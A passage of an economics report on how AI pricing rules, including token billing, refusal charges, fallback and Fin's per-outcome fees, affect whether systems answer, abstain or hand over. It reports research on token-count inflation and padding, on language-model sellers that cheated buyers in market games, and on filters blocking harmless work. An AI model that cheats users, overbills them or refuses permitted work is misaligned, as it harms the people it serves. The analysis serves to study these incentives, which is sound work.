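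### Fee-for-service and capitation

Health economists have studied the same contrast for decades. Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each service a doctor or hospital provides. Under capitation, it pays a fixed sum per patient for a period, however much care the patient needs. A fixed payment per case lies between the two. Medicare began paying hospitals this way in 1983, having previously reimbursed their costs.

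*Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986) models a physician who cares about both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit. The physician values a dollar of patient benefit as much as α dollars of profit. If α is 1, the physician is a "perfect agent", who weighs the two equally. Ellis and McGuire thought α was most likely between 0 and 1, because hospitals have so much bargaining power.

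For example, four successive days in hospital might benefit a patient by $1,000, $700, $450 and $100, and cost $400 each. The best stay is three days, since the fourth costs more than it is worth. If the insurer reimburses all costs, the hospital loses nothing by adding days, and the physician orders all four. If the insurer pays a fixed amount per case and α is 0.5, the physician counts the benefits at half their value, as $500, $350, $225 and $50. Only the first exceeds the $400 cost, so the patient goes home after one day.

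Ellis and McGuire propose mixing the two systems. The insurer pays a smaller fixed amount plus a fraction of the costs, and the best fraction is 1 − α. In this example, that fraction is half, so each day costs the hospital $200 and the physician orders three days.

There is evidence that health care providers respond strongly to payment. In Seattle, researchers compared a health maintenance organisation (HMO), which provides care for a fixed premium, with fully insured fee-for-service care. The HMO's patients had about 40% fewer hospital admissions, and spending on them was about 25% lower. These figures measure the size of the response, but not how much of the missing care was needed.

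Fixed payment also affects which cases a provider accepts. A hospital gains from cheap patients and loses on expensive ones, so it has a reason to avoid expensive patients. An AI seller with a fixed price per case can likewise gain by keeping quick cases and handing over those that need a lot of computing. This can do harm because the expensive cases aren't always the doubtful ones. The seller might hand over a long case whose answer is quite certain and keep a short question about drug doses whose answer is not.

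Ellis and McGuire's α is also useful in the small model, where the seller has so far cared only about money. Suppose that it values a dollar of benefit to the people served at α dollars of its own, and that it faces no error penalty. Its threshold is then

q* − (p − a) / (α(V + H)),

where V + H is the difference between the value of a correct answer and that of a wrong one, or $500 in the running example. At a price of $1, a seller with an α of just 0.01 has a threshold of 0.72. With an α of 0.1, it is 0.90, close to the best. So a little concern for users goes a long way when the stakes are hundreds of times the price. If V + H is only $5, an α of 0.1 makes no difference and the seller answers everything.

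This is a fairly strong reason to doubt that a price of a dollar per answer would corrupt decisions about serious matters, but it depends on whether a company still has any such concern once its managers have revenue targets.

### When buyers can't judge what they need

A car owner whose engine stops working usually can't tell whether it needs a small adjustment or an expensive replacement. Economists call such a service a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define a credence good as one where the expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. The expert can provide too little, provide too much, or charge for work they never did.

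Someone who asks an AI system a question is often in this position. The system's answer is the cheap treatment, and a handover to a human is the expensive one. Answering a case that needed a human is undertreatment, in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's terms.

They show that competition can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if customers stay with the expert who makes the diagnosis, and if at least one of two other conditions holds. The first is *liability*, meaning an expert can't get away with an inadequate treatment. The second is *verifiability*, meaning customers can check which treatment they received, even if they don't know which one they needed.

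With verifiability alone, the expert's profit margins must be equal. Say a cheap repair costs the mechanic $2 and an expensive one $6. At prices of $3 and $7, the mechanic earns $1 on either and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. At $3 and $8, the mechanic always earns more on the expensive repair, and at $4 and $7, on the cheap one. Customers who understand this will choose a mechanic with equal margins.

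Verifiability often holds for handovers, because a customer can usually tell when a human has taken over. Equal margins would then mean equal pay for answers and handovers, after costs. This seems to contradict the last row of the table, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer's expert faces no error penalty in this case. The expert is indifferent between the treatments, and they assume that an indifferent expert does the right thing. Even a small penalty for errors would therefore push the seller towards handing over everything, and a small bonus for answers would push it towards answering everything.

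If neither condition holds, the expert always provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers who expect this may stop buying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that a doctor's professional ethics may substitute for liability, but not in a profit-seeking institution. They connect this with complaints that HMOs gave cheap treatments to patients who needed expensive ones. In the small model, this means α may be close to zero for a company.

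In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Alexander Erlei (2025) tested these predictions with language models as the experts. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both sellers and buyers, in markets with four of each. Without a liability rule, no buyer approached a seller in any simulation. The sellers set high prices and intended to cheat, and the buyers expected them to. The sellers cheated less when instructed to care about the buyers' payoffs as well as their own. Liability helped, but verifiability didn't, even when the players were human.

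The liability rule in these games made it impossible for a seller to leave a serious problem unsolved, but Erlei notes that real liability rules are imperfectly enforced. The sellers also always knew what the buyer needed, so the experiments test whether sellers are honest, not how they act when unsure.

### Knowing the confidence and setting the threshold

The formula assumes that the seller knows q. The overconfident model from the previous section was right on only 88% of the cases it scored at 95%. With a penalty of $12.50, its seller expects to earn about 38 cents on each of these cases but loses an average of 50 cents. The penalty therefore gives the seller a reason to improve the model's calibration.

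Under a flat price or a refund, the seller has no reason to improve its system's confidence score, because the system answers at any confidence and the score never changes a decision. The score could still be valuable to users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers people who can choose between a fast mode and a slower, more expensive reasoning mode. They get the full benefit of reasoning only if they can reserve it for tasks where errors are likely.

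The formula also assumes that the seller controls the threshold. Sometimes the buyer does, and sets it to suit its own finances. A shop that pays $1 for an answer and $20 for an employee's time saves $19 whenever the bot answers. If a wrong answer costs the shop $100 in lost goodwill and the customer bears the rest of the harm, the shop's threshold is 1 − 19/100, or 0.81. That is better than the seller's choice under a refund, but still too low.

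When a model company and a cloud company supply a system together, the same contract can lead to different amounts of abstention, depending on which company sets the number of attempts. In Feng and Stiller's calculations, a model company that receives a share of a fixed price and bears none of the running costs earns the same from one attempt as from eight. The cloud company pays for the computing, so it prefers one attempt.

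### Reputation and competition

The last assumption is that the seller never needs the customer again. In reality, a buyer who notices too many mistakes may leave, and the lost profit acts as an error penalty that nobody wrote into the contract. Its size is roughly

(chance that the buyer notices an error) × (chance that the buyer then leaves) × (future profit lost).

If buyers notice half of all errors and leave after 5% of those, and each departure costs the seller $500 in future profit, the seller loses an average of $12.50 per error. At a price of $1, this loss happens to produce the best threshold without a penalty clause. If buyers notice only 5% of errors, the average loss is $1.25 and the threshold is 0.20. If they notice fewer than 4%, the loss has no effect on the threshold.

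Buyers notice handovers much more easily than errors. Suppose 1% of handovers drive a buyer away, and each lost buyer again costs the seller $500. Each handover then costs the seller $5 on average, so a is −$5. Even if buyers notice half of the errors, the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.52. A reputation for being unhelpful can therefore cancel much of the caution that a reputation for mistakes would create.

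*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) presents a similar model, in which a provider short of computing capacity sends some queries to a weaker AI model. Dissatisfied users ask again or give up, and some who give up leave for good. In one example, the weaker model needs 60 milliseconds per query, compared with 100 for the stronger one, but 60% of its answers fail, and 80% of the users who get a failed answer ask again. Each task then takes 1.92 attempts on average, so it uses 15% more capacity than it would with the stronger model.

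When users ask again after a bad answer, a provider with fixed subscription income bears the cost of the extra queries, while one that charges per answer and has spare capacity earns more from them. A user who believes a wrong answer doesn't ask again, so neither payment rule penalizes errors that users don't notice.

Reputation has had mixed results in experiments with AI agents. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents trade for 16 rounds. Letting buyers in some markets recognise sellers who had treated them badly had small and inconsistent effects on honesty and no clear effect on total welfare. Buyers mostly looked for low prices and ignored what the margins implied about a seller's motives. They could see only their own history with each seller, so the result is weak evidence about public ratings.

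*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) has a more encouraging result for agents that write product listings and invent claims to win sales. The marketplace can't check each claim and relies on customer complaints, which arrive late and are sometimes mistaken. With all four language models, a reputation penalty based on these complaints still gave better overall results than any alternative tested. Reputation can apparently work with poor information, as long as some misled customers eventually find out.

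In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's basic model, a customer whose repair was inadequate at least discovers that the car still doesn't work. A person with a wrong but plausible answer about tax law may never discover the problem. Dulleck et al., in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, mention a second definition of credence goods that fits this case better, which is goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as organic food.

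Competition has the same weakness. A seller with a better threshold can win customers only if they can see that it makes fewer mistakes. Otherwise, sellers compete on visible qualities such as price, speed and coverage, which all favour answering. Ellis and McGuire had a related worry that, under fixed payment, a hospital with a reputation for excellent care might attract the most expensive patients and could lose money as a result. Some AI companies also have little reputation to protect. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes a growing number of small providers that run language models for others and have less to lose than the large ones.

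A seller can promise compensation instead of relying on its reputation, but hidden errors weaken that promise too. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the promised sum must grow as failures become harder to prove. If a failure costs the client $500 and the client can prove one failure in four, the seller must promise $2,000 per proven failure for the client to break even on average. Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty so far above the actual loss. The seller's assets set another limit because, as *Three Ceilings* (2026) notes from earlier work on liability, a company can't pay out more than it has.

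Large penalties can work when errors come to light on their own. Riskified, which uses machine learning to screen online orders for fraud, covers the merchant's loss if an order it approved proves fraudulent, according to *Riskified Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. The rightful cardholder usually notices the charge and disputes it. In 2025 the company earned $344.6 million on $155.1 billion of merchandise, or about 22 cents per $100, MarketBeat reports.

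A fraudulent $100 order therefore costs Riskified about 450 times its average revenue on an order of that size. If it earned that average on every approval and nothing on a rejection, it would approve only orders at least 99.8% likely to be genuine. Without the guarantee, a merchant that makes $30 on a genuine $100 order and loses $70 of goods on a fraudulent one would accept any order more than 70% likely to be genuine. Riskified's customers seem to stay, so it presumably approves more orders than this simple calculation implies, perhaps because it charges more for risky orders or because merchants would leave if it turned away too many good customers.

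## What do token and image prices charge for "I don't know" or a refusal?

Riskified loses hundreds of times its usual fee when it approves a fraudulent order. When a company sells text by the token, its price includes no such penalty for a wrong answer, but it charges for "I don't know" because those words are tokens too. Its fee for abstaining is therefore above zero and depends on how much text the system produces before giving up.

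### The price of "I don't know"

xAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for grok-4.7, so a 1,000-token prompt costs $0.002. The model can reply with a 20-token "I don't know" or a 1,500-token guess. It may also produce 5,000 tokens of internal reasoning first, which the user pays for at the output rate.

| Reply | Without reasoning | With 5,000 reasoning tokens |
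|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" (20 tokens) | $0.0021 | $0.032 |
| Guess (1,500 tokens) | $0.011 | $0.041 |

The guess brings in about five times as much as the abstention without reasoning, but only 28% more with reasoning. The difference is about 0.9 cents in both cases, and not all of that is profit, because the seller pays to generate the longer reply.

Reasoning narrows the gap only if the model reasons before it abstains. If it recognised at once that it couldn't answer, the user would pay $0.0021, compared with $0.041 for a guess. Giving up early would save the user time and nearly four cents, but it would bring the seller the least revenue. A seller paid by the token therefore has less reason to build a model that quickly recognises a question it can't answer than one that recognises it after a long attempt.

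These figures also depend on the guess being long. For a question about a minor poet's birth year, a bare guess takes perhaps five tokens and earns slightly less than "I don't know". A 300-token explanation of why the records disagree, with suggestions for where to look, would earn $0.0038, almost twice as much as either. Under token prices, longer replies earn more whether or not they contain an answer, so guessing pays better than abstaining mainly in tasks where an attempt is long, such as writing a program or a legal memo.

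A small expected loss from wrong answers can offset the 0.9 cents. By the formula in the previous section, a seller that expected to lose 11 cents per wrong answer would set its threshold at 0.92, the best one in the running example. If a lost customer costs $500 in future profit, 11 cents corresponds to about one customer leaving per 4,500 errors. But an equally small number leaving because of unhelpful replies would cancel the effect. At token prices, how customers react to errors and abstentions probably matters much more than the length of the reply.

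The seller also influences how much reasoning the user buys. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. The user then decides whether to use the service and how much reasoning to request. The provider in this model wants accurate answers and short delays as well as token sales. Because users can change the default or leave, the provider is also limited in how high it can set the price and the default. But many users never look at such settings, so they have less protection.

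### Tokens that the user can't count

So far, this section has assumed that providers bill honestly. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco and colleagues examine why they might not. They treat the sale as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose actions it can't fully observe. Here the user is the principal and sees only the text, while the provider is the agent and sees the tokens that the model generated.

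The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The user pays twice as much for the same word. The provider's profit is the payment for the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the actual tokens and of any computing used for the deception. Splitting tokens at random costs almost nothing, so overreporting is profitable as long as nobody notices. Competition can make this worse, because a dishonest provider can advertise a lower price per token and recover the difference by inflating the count.

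Requiring providers to reveal how likely the model was to choose each token could let users challenge an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one to overcharge. The researchers' simple algorithm splits some of the tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't.

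The researchers tested the algorithm on replies to 600 prompts. Providers often restrict a model to its most likely next tokens, using just enough of them to cover a set share of the total probability. With a small Llama model, the algorithm could overcharge users by up to 11.2% when that share was 99%, 1.8% when it was 95% and 0.28% when it was 90%. The tests used a setting that makes the model's choice of words unusually random, as a user might want for creative writing. The results show how much a provider could overcharge without being caught, but the researchers don't accuse any company of overcharging this way.

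The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. Among prices that add up a charge for each token, only those based on the characters in each token remove the provider's reason to misreport. Profit margins would then vary between replies, but the provider could choose a price per character that kept its average margin the same.

None of this shows that token prices discourage abstention, because the misreporting starts after the model has written its reply and doesn't change it. Charging by the character would remove the reason to miscount tokens, but it would do little to encourage a model to abstain when it should, because longer replies would still earn more. At about four characters per token, $6 per million tokens becomes $1.50 per million characters, and the long guess still brings in 0.9 cents more than "I don't know".

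Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the user doesn't see the text. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied three recent schemes for auditing token counts and found that a provider could overstate hidden reasoning many times over without detection. The auditor in these schemes can inspect only evidence that the provider supplies. The paper concludes that honest billing needs evidence from outside the provider's control, for example from a third party that reruns the request. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a sequential statistical test to check a provider's reports for misreported token counts.

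A provider can also make the model write longer replies, so that the token count is accurate but the user pays for padding. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a test for this that uses only the replies. The user pushes the model towards longer output, much as the provider may already have done. If the service is already padding its replies, this second push should lengthen them only a little. Seven of 15 commercial services behaved consistently with padding. This is better evidence about real services than a laboratory demonstration, but it doesn't establish intent, since training can also make a model wordy.

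Whether padding favours guessing depends on what the provider pads. Adding 5,000 tokens of unnecessary reasoning raises the bills for an answer and for "I don't know" by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. If a provider instead lengthens all visible text by half, the guess gains 750 tokens and the abstention gains 10, so the gap grows by half.

### Paying again for another try

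A seller that charges for each answer can also earn more when dissatisfied users ask again. In *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI*, Mahmood (2024) assumes that users keep trying until they are satisfied. If each attempt costs p and has a probability V of satisfying the user, users need 1/V attempts on average, at an expected cost of p/V. For the $0.011 guess, the expected cost is 2.2 cents if half of all attempts succeed and 1.4 cents if four in five do.

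Retrying in a conversation often costs more, because earlier messages, including the first attempt, count as input. At grok-4.7's rates, a second 1,500-token attempt costs about $0.014 instead of $0.011. xAI discounts input it has stored, which reduces the extra charge.

Competition limits what a seller can gain from failed attempts. In Mahmood's model, users choose the product with the lowest ratio of price to success rate (p/V), so a product that succeeds half as often as its rival must cost half as much to keep its users. The model also assumes that users keep trying after a failure, but the datasets Mahmood cites average only 1.3 and 2.3 rounds per conversation. Presumably some of those users were satisfied early and others gave up.

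Mahmood's model has no separate category for "I don't know." In open-ended tasks, it counts an answer as correct if the user is satisfied, so a convincing wrong answer can count as a success, while an honest abstention usually counts as a failure. If sellers compete on this measure, they have a reason to prefer the convincing wrong answer, and this incentive depends little on token prices.

Image models normally return a picture, good or bad, so they rarely abstain. If one image in four is usable, xAI's price of 4 cents an image comes to 16 cents per usable image. An eight-second video at 8 cents a second costs 64 cents, or $1.92 per usable video if two out of three fail. Buyers can usually see what is wrong with a picture, so competition on p/V should work fairly well.

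### What companies charge for a refusal

A refusal can come from the model or from a filter, a separate program that checks requests or replies and can stop them. Developers call this filter a classifier. In documentation for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic classed refusals that the model writes as standard text responses. At grok-4.7's rates, a 50-token refusal of a 1,000-token prompt would cost $0.0023, hardly more than "I don't know". Companies differ much more in what they charge when a filter stops a request or reply.

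The table compares the sellers' billing rules. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gives Anthropic's June rule, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives its September rule. Google's rules come from its *Billing* and *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*. Black Forest Labs, which sells an image generator, gives its rule in *Do I Get Charged for Failed API Calls?*. OpenAI describes its filters in *Safety checks* and *Cybersecurity checks*, but neither gives a billing rule. The last column compares the seller's revenue from a blocked request with its revenue from an answer.

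| Company and date | Charge for a blocked request | Who bears the charge or lost sale if the block is a mistake | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nothing before any output | Anthropic | Lower |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | The prompt in three categories, nothing in the others, if there is no output yet | The customer in those three, Anthropic in the others | Lower |
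| xAI, October 2026 | 5 cents before generation, the usual price afterwards | The customer | Higher for most short requests |
| Google, Veo 3.1 video, 2026 | Nothing | Google | Lower |
| Google, Gemini models, 2026 | Nothing if the request ends in a 400 or 500 error | Google | Lower |
| Black Forest Labs, June 2026 | Nothing if the request returns an error | Black Forest Labs | Lower |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Not stated | Unclear | Unclear |

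#### Anthropic

Anthropic has changed its rule on charging for blocked requests more than once. In the Claude 4 period, it told developers they would pay for output up to the point where a filter stopped the reply. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues announced that requests blocked before any output would be free on all of the company's production models. They described the filters on the new Claude Fable 5 as deliberately conservative and warned that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. Anthropic was knowingly accepting false alarms, so it was reasonable not to charge customers for them.

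By September, Anthropic was charging for some of these refusals again. The customer now pays for the prompt if the filter detects possible biological harm, help with developing a competing AI model, or an attempt to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning. Blocks for cybersecurity and other harms remain free. Anthropic says it charges because it wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards and because it measures few false positives in these three categories.

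The first reason makes sense because, under the June rule, someone who tried 10,000 rewordings of a forbidden request would pay nothing if the filter blocked them all. Only Anthropic's rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time, would restrict them. But the new charge would hardly stop a determined attacker either, since 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens cost $20 at grok-4.7's input rate. It would be a better deterrent with longer prompts or a more expensive model.

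The second reason is weaker, because a low number of mistakes doesn't imply a low rate. If one filter blocks 200 requests a day and 60 of those blocks are mistaken, while another blocks 20,000 and 1,000 are mistaken, the first makes far fewer mistakes but has a higher error rate (30% against 5%). The rate matters more to a customer deciding whether the charge is fair, and Anthropic's explanation doesn't include it.

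What counts as a mistake is also debatable. Anthropic says refusals over internal reasoning usually happen because a prompt asks the model to include its thinking in the reply, and the developer may have forgotten that a tool's description contains this request. The filter is then working as intended, but a well-meaning developer pays for each refusal until someone finds the wording. The category for competing models also protects Anthropic's business, and the company acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

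Even so, Anthropic doesn't appear to gain revenue by refusing. At grok-4.7's rates, a billed refusal of a 1,000-token prompt would bring in $0.002, while answering it in 500 tokens would bring in $0.005. The rule may have more effect on the quality of the filters, because Anthropic loses a whole sale when it blocks a cybersecurity request by mistake but only part of one when it blocks a biology request by mistake. It therefore has less financial reason to correct mistaken biology blocks.

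When a block comes after the model has started writing, however, Anthropic charges for the prompt and the output already sent, and tells customers to discard that output as incomplete. The customer therefore pays for unusable text in every category.

#### xAI

xAI's 5-cent fee, which applies in one of its interfaces for developers, is ten times the price of a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer. The model would have to produce 8,000 tokens of output and reasoning for an answer to earn as much, and xAI avoids the cost of generating them when it blocks the request.

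This is a clear case where a seller can earn more by refusing. Suppose xAI handles a million requests at half a cent each, for $5,000 in total, and wrongly blocks one in a thousand. It loses $5 in sales and collects $50 in fees, which raises its revenue by 0.9%. That gain is probably too small to justify a stricter filter, since a developer would notice the fees and might leave. But the customer pays for the filter's mistakes, and xAI has no direct financial reason to reduce them.

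The fee is a stronger deterrent than Anthropic's charge. An attacker who triggered it 10,000 times would owe $500, compared with $20 under Anthropic's charge. But a developer whose users send the forbidden requests would owe the same amount, so the developer has a reason to check requests before passing them on.

#### Google

Google doesn't charge for a Veo 3.1 video if its safety filters or other problems with the audio prevent the video from appearing, but the blocked request can still count against the user's quota. The forum post *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share* describes three failed attempts at a scene from a 1940s historical documentary, including one with an empty street. Google charged nothing, but the attempts used three of the developer's ten daily requests. In *Harmless prompt blocked for safety, still counted against quota*, unmarco reports that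 the older Veo 2 blocked a prompt about a row of old shops three times.

Two complaints are too few to show how often this happens, but they are consistent with Google's general rule that requests that fail with an error are free but count towards the customer's limit. Google makes no extra money from the limit in these cases, because a customer who has run out of requests can't buy another video that day.

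It is less clear whether Google charges for text refusals. Under a 2025 price list, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, customers paid only for the input when a response from an older model was filtered. Under the current rule, a request is free if it ends in a 400 error (a problem with the request) or a 500 error (a fault on the server). That rule may not cover every refusal, because a refusal can also arrive as a normal response, as it does at Anthropic.

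A user's post titled *Issue* reports that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts for free, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about them and writes a refusal, and Google bills for both the reasoning and the refusal. The user also believes that Google adds hidden safety instructions to the prompt and charges for those. If the report is right, customers now pay for mistaken refusals that used to be free, and Google can earn nearly as much from a refusal after long reasoning as from an answer. But this is one user's account, and the hidden instructions would be hard for outsiders to verify.

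The Veo rule may also matter less now, because Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* recommends another model, Gemini Omni Flash, for most videos. *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable* is a complaint about losing credits when safety filters block harmless artistic videos from that model.

#### OpenAI and the image generators

OpenAI's *Am I charged for a credit when my generation fails?* stated that failed generations would cost nothing on DALL·E 2, its early image generator. OpenAI's current guidance on text mostly covers how requests are handled. OpenAI may hold back a reply while it runs extra checks, and if a check fails, the user sees no tokens. Suspicious cybersecurity requests can return an error, sometimes partway through a reply.

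OpenAI users have complained about charges for refused or blocked requests. In *Openai keeps billing me for failed requests* (2024), one user reports a bill of more than $100 for failed requests, and another attributes it to hidden reasoning the model did before refusing. Others describe losing Sora video credits on requests blocked before any generation, and paying for image edits that moderation had stopped. These posts suggest that the DALL·E 2 promise doesn't cover everything OpenAI sells, but they don't establish what OpenAI's rule is.

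For a company whose product depends on an OpenAI model, a mistaken block may do much more harm through lost access than through a few cents of wasted tokens. If an organisation repeatedly sends requests that OpenAI rates as high risk, OpenAI sends a warning and can later cut off the organisation's access to GPT-5, usually after seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user, and says it currently can't reverse such a block. It acknowledges that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

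OpenAI also lets buyers decide whether to show a reply. With the option described in OpenAI's *Moderation*, the model replies as usual and the buyer receives scores for how harmful the prompt and reply might be. The buyer presumably pays for the reply whether or not they show it, so OpenAI's revenue wouldn't depend on how strict the buyer is.

Image companies more often absorb the cost. Black Forest Labs doesn't charge for requests that return an error. Stability AI blurs images that its filter flags, and doesn't charge the user if the flag was a mistake. If it has already generated the picture, it loses the sale and the money it spent on computing. That loss is only a few cents if its prices resemble xAI's, so the damage from letting a harmful image through could easily outweigh the incentive to relax the filter.

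### Fallback to another model

If a filter stops a request to one model, Anthropic lets customers have the same request sent to another, often less capable, model with different safeguards. Anthropic calls this fallback. In this report's terms, it turns a refusal into a deferral.

The customer pays the second model's rates for its work. The rules above determine whether the customer also pays for the first attempt. The next table assumes grok-4.7's prices for both models, a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token final answer.

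| What happens | First attempt | Fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first model answers | $0.005 | – | $0.005 |
| Cybersecurity block before any output | $0 | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| Biology block before any output | $0.002 | $0.005 | $0.007 |
| Block after 300 tokens, and the second model starts again | $0.0038 | $0.005 | $0.0088 |

Switching models in a long conversation could cost much more than any of these amounts. AI companies store a model's work on the earlier part of a conversation, which they call prompt caching, so that the model doesn't have to process that part again for each new message. The second model can't use what the first one stored. Bricken and colleagues explain that storing text costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long Anthropic keeps it, while reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price.

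For a conversation of 100,000 tokens at $2 per million, storing everything again would cost 25 or 40 cents, while reading it would cost 2 cents. Anthropic therefore gives the customer a credit, so that the retry costs only what it would have if the whole conversation had taken place on the second model.

The credit is automatic if Anthropic's own software handles the retry. Developers who handle retries themselves must send back the code that came with the refusal, along with the same prompt, within five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. Refusals from Claude Haiku 5.5 earn no credit, so its customers pay the full cost of switching. The credit also applies only to retries on certain other Claude models. A customer who took the blocked conversation to a competitor would pay to process all of it, so the credit helps Anthropic keep the sale.

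A seller can earn money from deferral when it also owns the model that takes over, as Anthropic does with fallback. If the two models have similar prices, Anthropic receives about as much for a handover as for an answer, and may receive slightly more in the billed categories, so it loses little revenue when a filter is too cautious. Bricken and colleagues present fallback as a way to release a powerful model sooner, with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity and full ability elsewhere. Anthropic would not receive such a payment for a handover to a human expert.

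The customer has to wait for the failed attempt and may still get a worse answer. If the second model is overloaded, the refusal stands. After a successful fallback, Anthropic normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. This keeps the customer from paying repeatedly for the same refusal, but after one mistaken block, the weaker second model may also answer harmless questions that the first would have handled better.

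## What happens when customer-service AI is paid per resolved case?

A customer-service bot usually hands cases over to the buyer's own employees rather than to another of the seller's models, so the seller earns nothing from a handover unless the contract sets a price for it. Fin, the bot that Intercom launched in 2023, is the main case here because its seller charges for some handovers but not others. Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce, a large seller of business software, completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the company in September 2026, as Dina reports in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (2026). Many of Fin's help pages still use the name Intercom.

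### Fin's rules

Intercom charges $0.99 for each chat or email conversation that ends in an "outcome". One kind of outcome is a resolution, which is *confirmed* if the customer says Fin's answer helped and *assumed* if the customer stops writing after it. For businesses that use another company's help-desk software, Fin's published rules treat a resolution as assumed after 24 hours without a reply from the customer. If the customer later returns to the same conversation and asks for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom removes the charge.

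The table shows what the business pays for each thing Fin might do when unsure. A *procedure* is a series of steps the business writes for a particular kind of case, such as a disputed payment.

| What Fin does | What happens next | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The customer says it helped, or leaves | $0.99 |
| Answers | The customer asks for a person | Nothing |
| Asks a clarifying question | The customer leaves | Nothing |
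| Says that it has no answer | An employee replies | Nothing |
| Escalates by default, or under a general rule | An employee takes over | Nothing |
| Hands over as a step in a procedure | An employee takes over | $0.99 |

A frustrated customer who gives up without saying so therefore counts as a success, as Intercom acknowledges. If Fin detects the frustration and transfers the customer to a person, the business pays nothing.

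Some businesses have Fin collect information, such as an order number, before it brings in an employee. If a customer asks for a person but stops replying before giving that information, Intercom still charges for a resolution. That is hard to reconcile with its promise, on the same page, that a conversation is free if the customer explicitly asks for a human. Phone outcomes cost $1.99 each, and a call counts as resolved if the caller has heard at least one answer and the line then drops for any reason.

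It is fair that businesses don't pay when Fin only asks a clarifying question. But this rule can make guessing more profitable for Intercom, even when asking would help more customers. Suppose 100 customers write that their order is wrong, without saying how, and 20 of them close the chat before reading the first reply. If Fin guesses at the problem and satisfies 40 of the remaining 80, Intercom earns $59.40, because the 20 who left also count as resolved. If Fin asks what is wrong first, and as a result satisfies 55 of the 80, Intercom earns $54.45, because the 20 who left don't count.

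Removing the charge when a customer returns narrows this gap only if the customer notices the mistake and goes back to the same conversation. As worded, the rule doesn't cover a customer who phones, starts a new chat or switches to another company.

### Why Intercom began charging for handoffs

Intercom charged only for resolutions until 12 March 2026, when it switched to charging for outcomes, which also include handoffs that a business has built into a procedure. *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), by Intercom's chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, explains that businesses were using Fin for subscription changes, disputed transactions and billing problems, where their own policies often required an employee to confirm the result. Fin would gather the details, make changes in other systems and pass the case on, but Intercom couldn't charge for this under the old pricing. Curran argues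 that full automation isn't always appropriate, and that Intercom's pricing should also cover Fin's work on cases that a person finishes.

For cases like these, the change removed a financial penalty for handing over to a person. Before the change, a business that wanted an employee to approve every refund got most of the work done for free, and Intercom would have earned more by persuading it to let Fin complete refunds alone.

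The change does much less for cases where Fin is unsure. Intercom describes a procedure handoff as something the business designed and an escalation as a safety net. For example, a procedure can send every disputed payment to an employee, however confident Fin is about it. When Fin can't resolve a question in an ordinary conversation, the transfer counts as an escalation and is free. Intercom therefore charges $0.99 for a planned handoff but nothing for most transfers made because Fin is unsure.

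Suppose Fin is unsure about 100 conversations, and 30 of them would end as resolutions if it answered. Intercom earns $29.70 if Fin answers all 100, nothing if Fin escalates them by default, and $99 if Fin hands them all over under procedures the business has written. The same transfers can therefore earn Intercom nothing or more than three times as much as answering, depending on a setting the business controls.

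Intercom would still charge $29.70 if ten of those 30 customers had left with a wrong answer. The other 70 would reach an employee later than they needed to, but the delay costs Intercom nothing directly, so, as with refunds, the company may as well let its system try.

Computing costs can change this, as they did at first for Intercom. According to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), Intercom expected each resolution to cost $1.21 when it set the price at $0.99. At that cost, the 30 resolutions would have lost $6.60, and escalating everything would have been better for that month's profit. Intercom sold resolutions at a loss anyway, presumably to win customers while it waited for costs to fall. Its chief executive says that Fin later reached the margins of ordinary software, so each extra resolution now adds to profit. But the early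 losses show that a seller may care more about growth than about the profit on each answer.

If an employee costs $30 an hour, a procedure handoff is worth its $0.99 price to the business when Fin's preparation saves the employee at least two minutes. When Fin has nothing useful to prepare, the business can write a general escalation rule instead and pay nothing. A business that understands the pricing will therefore avoid paying for many of its handoffs, and Intercom is unlikely to earn the full $99 on 100 doubtful conversations.

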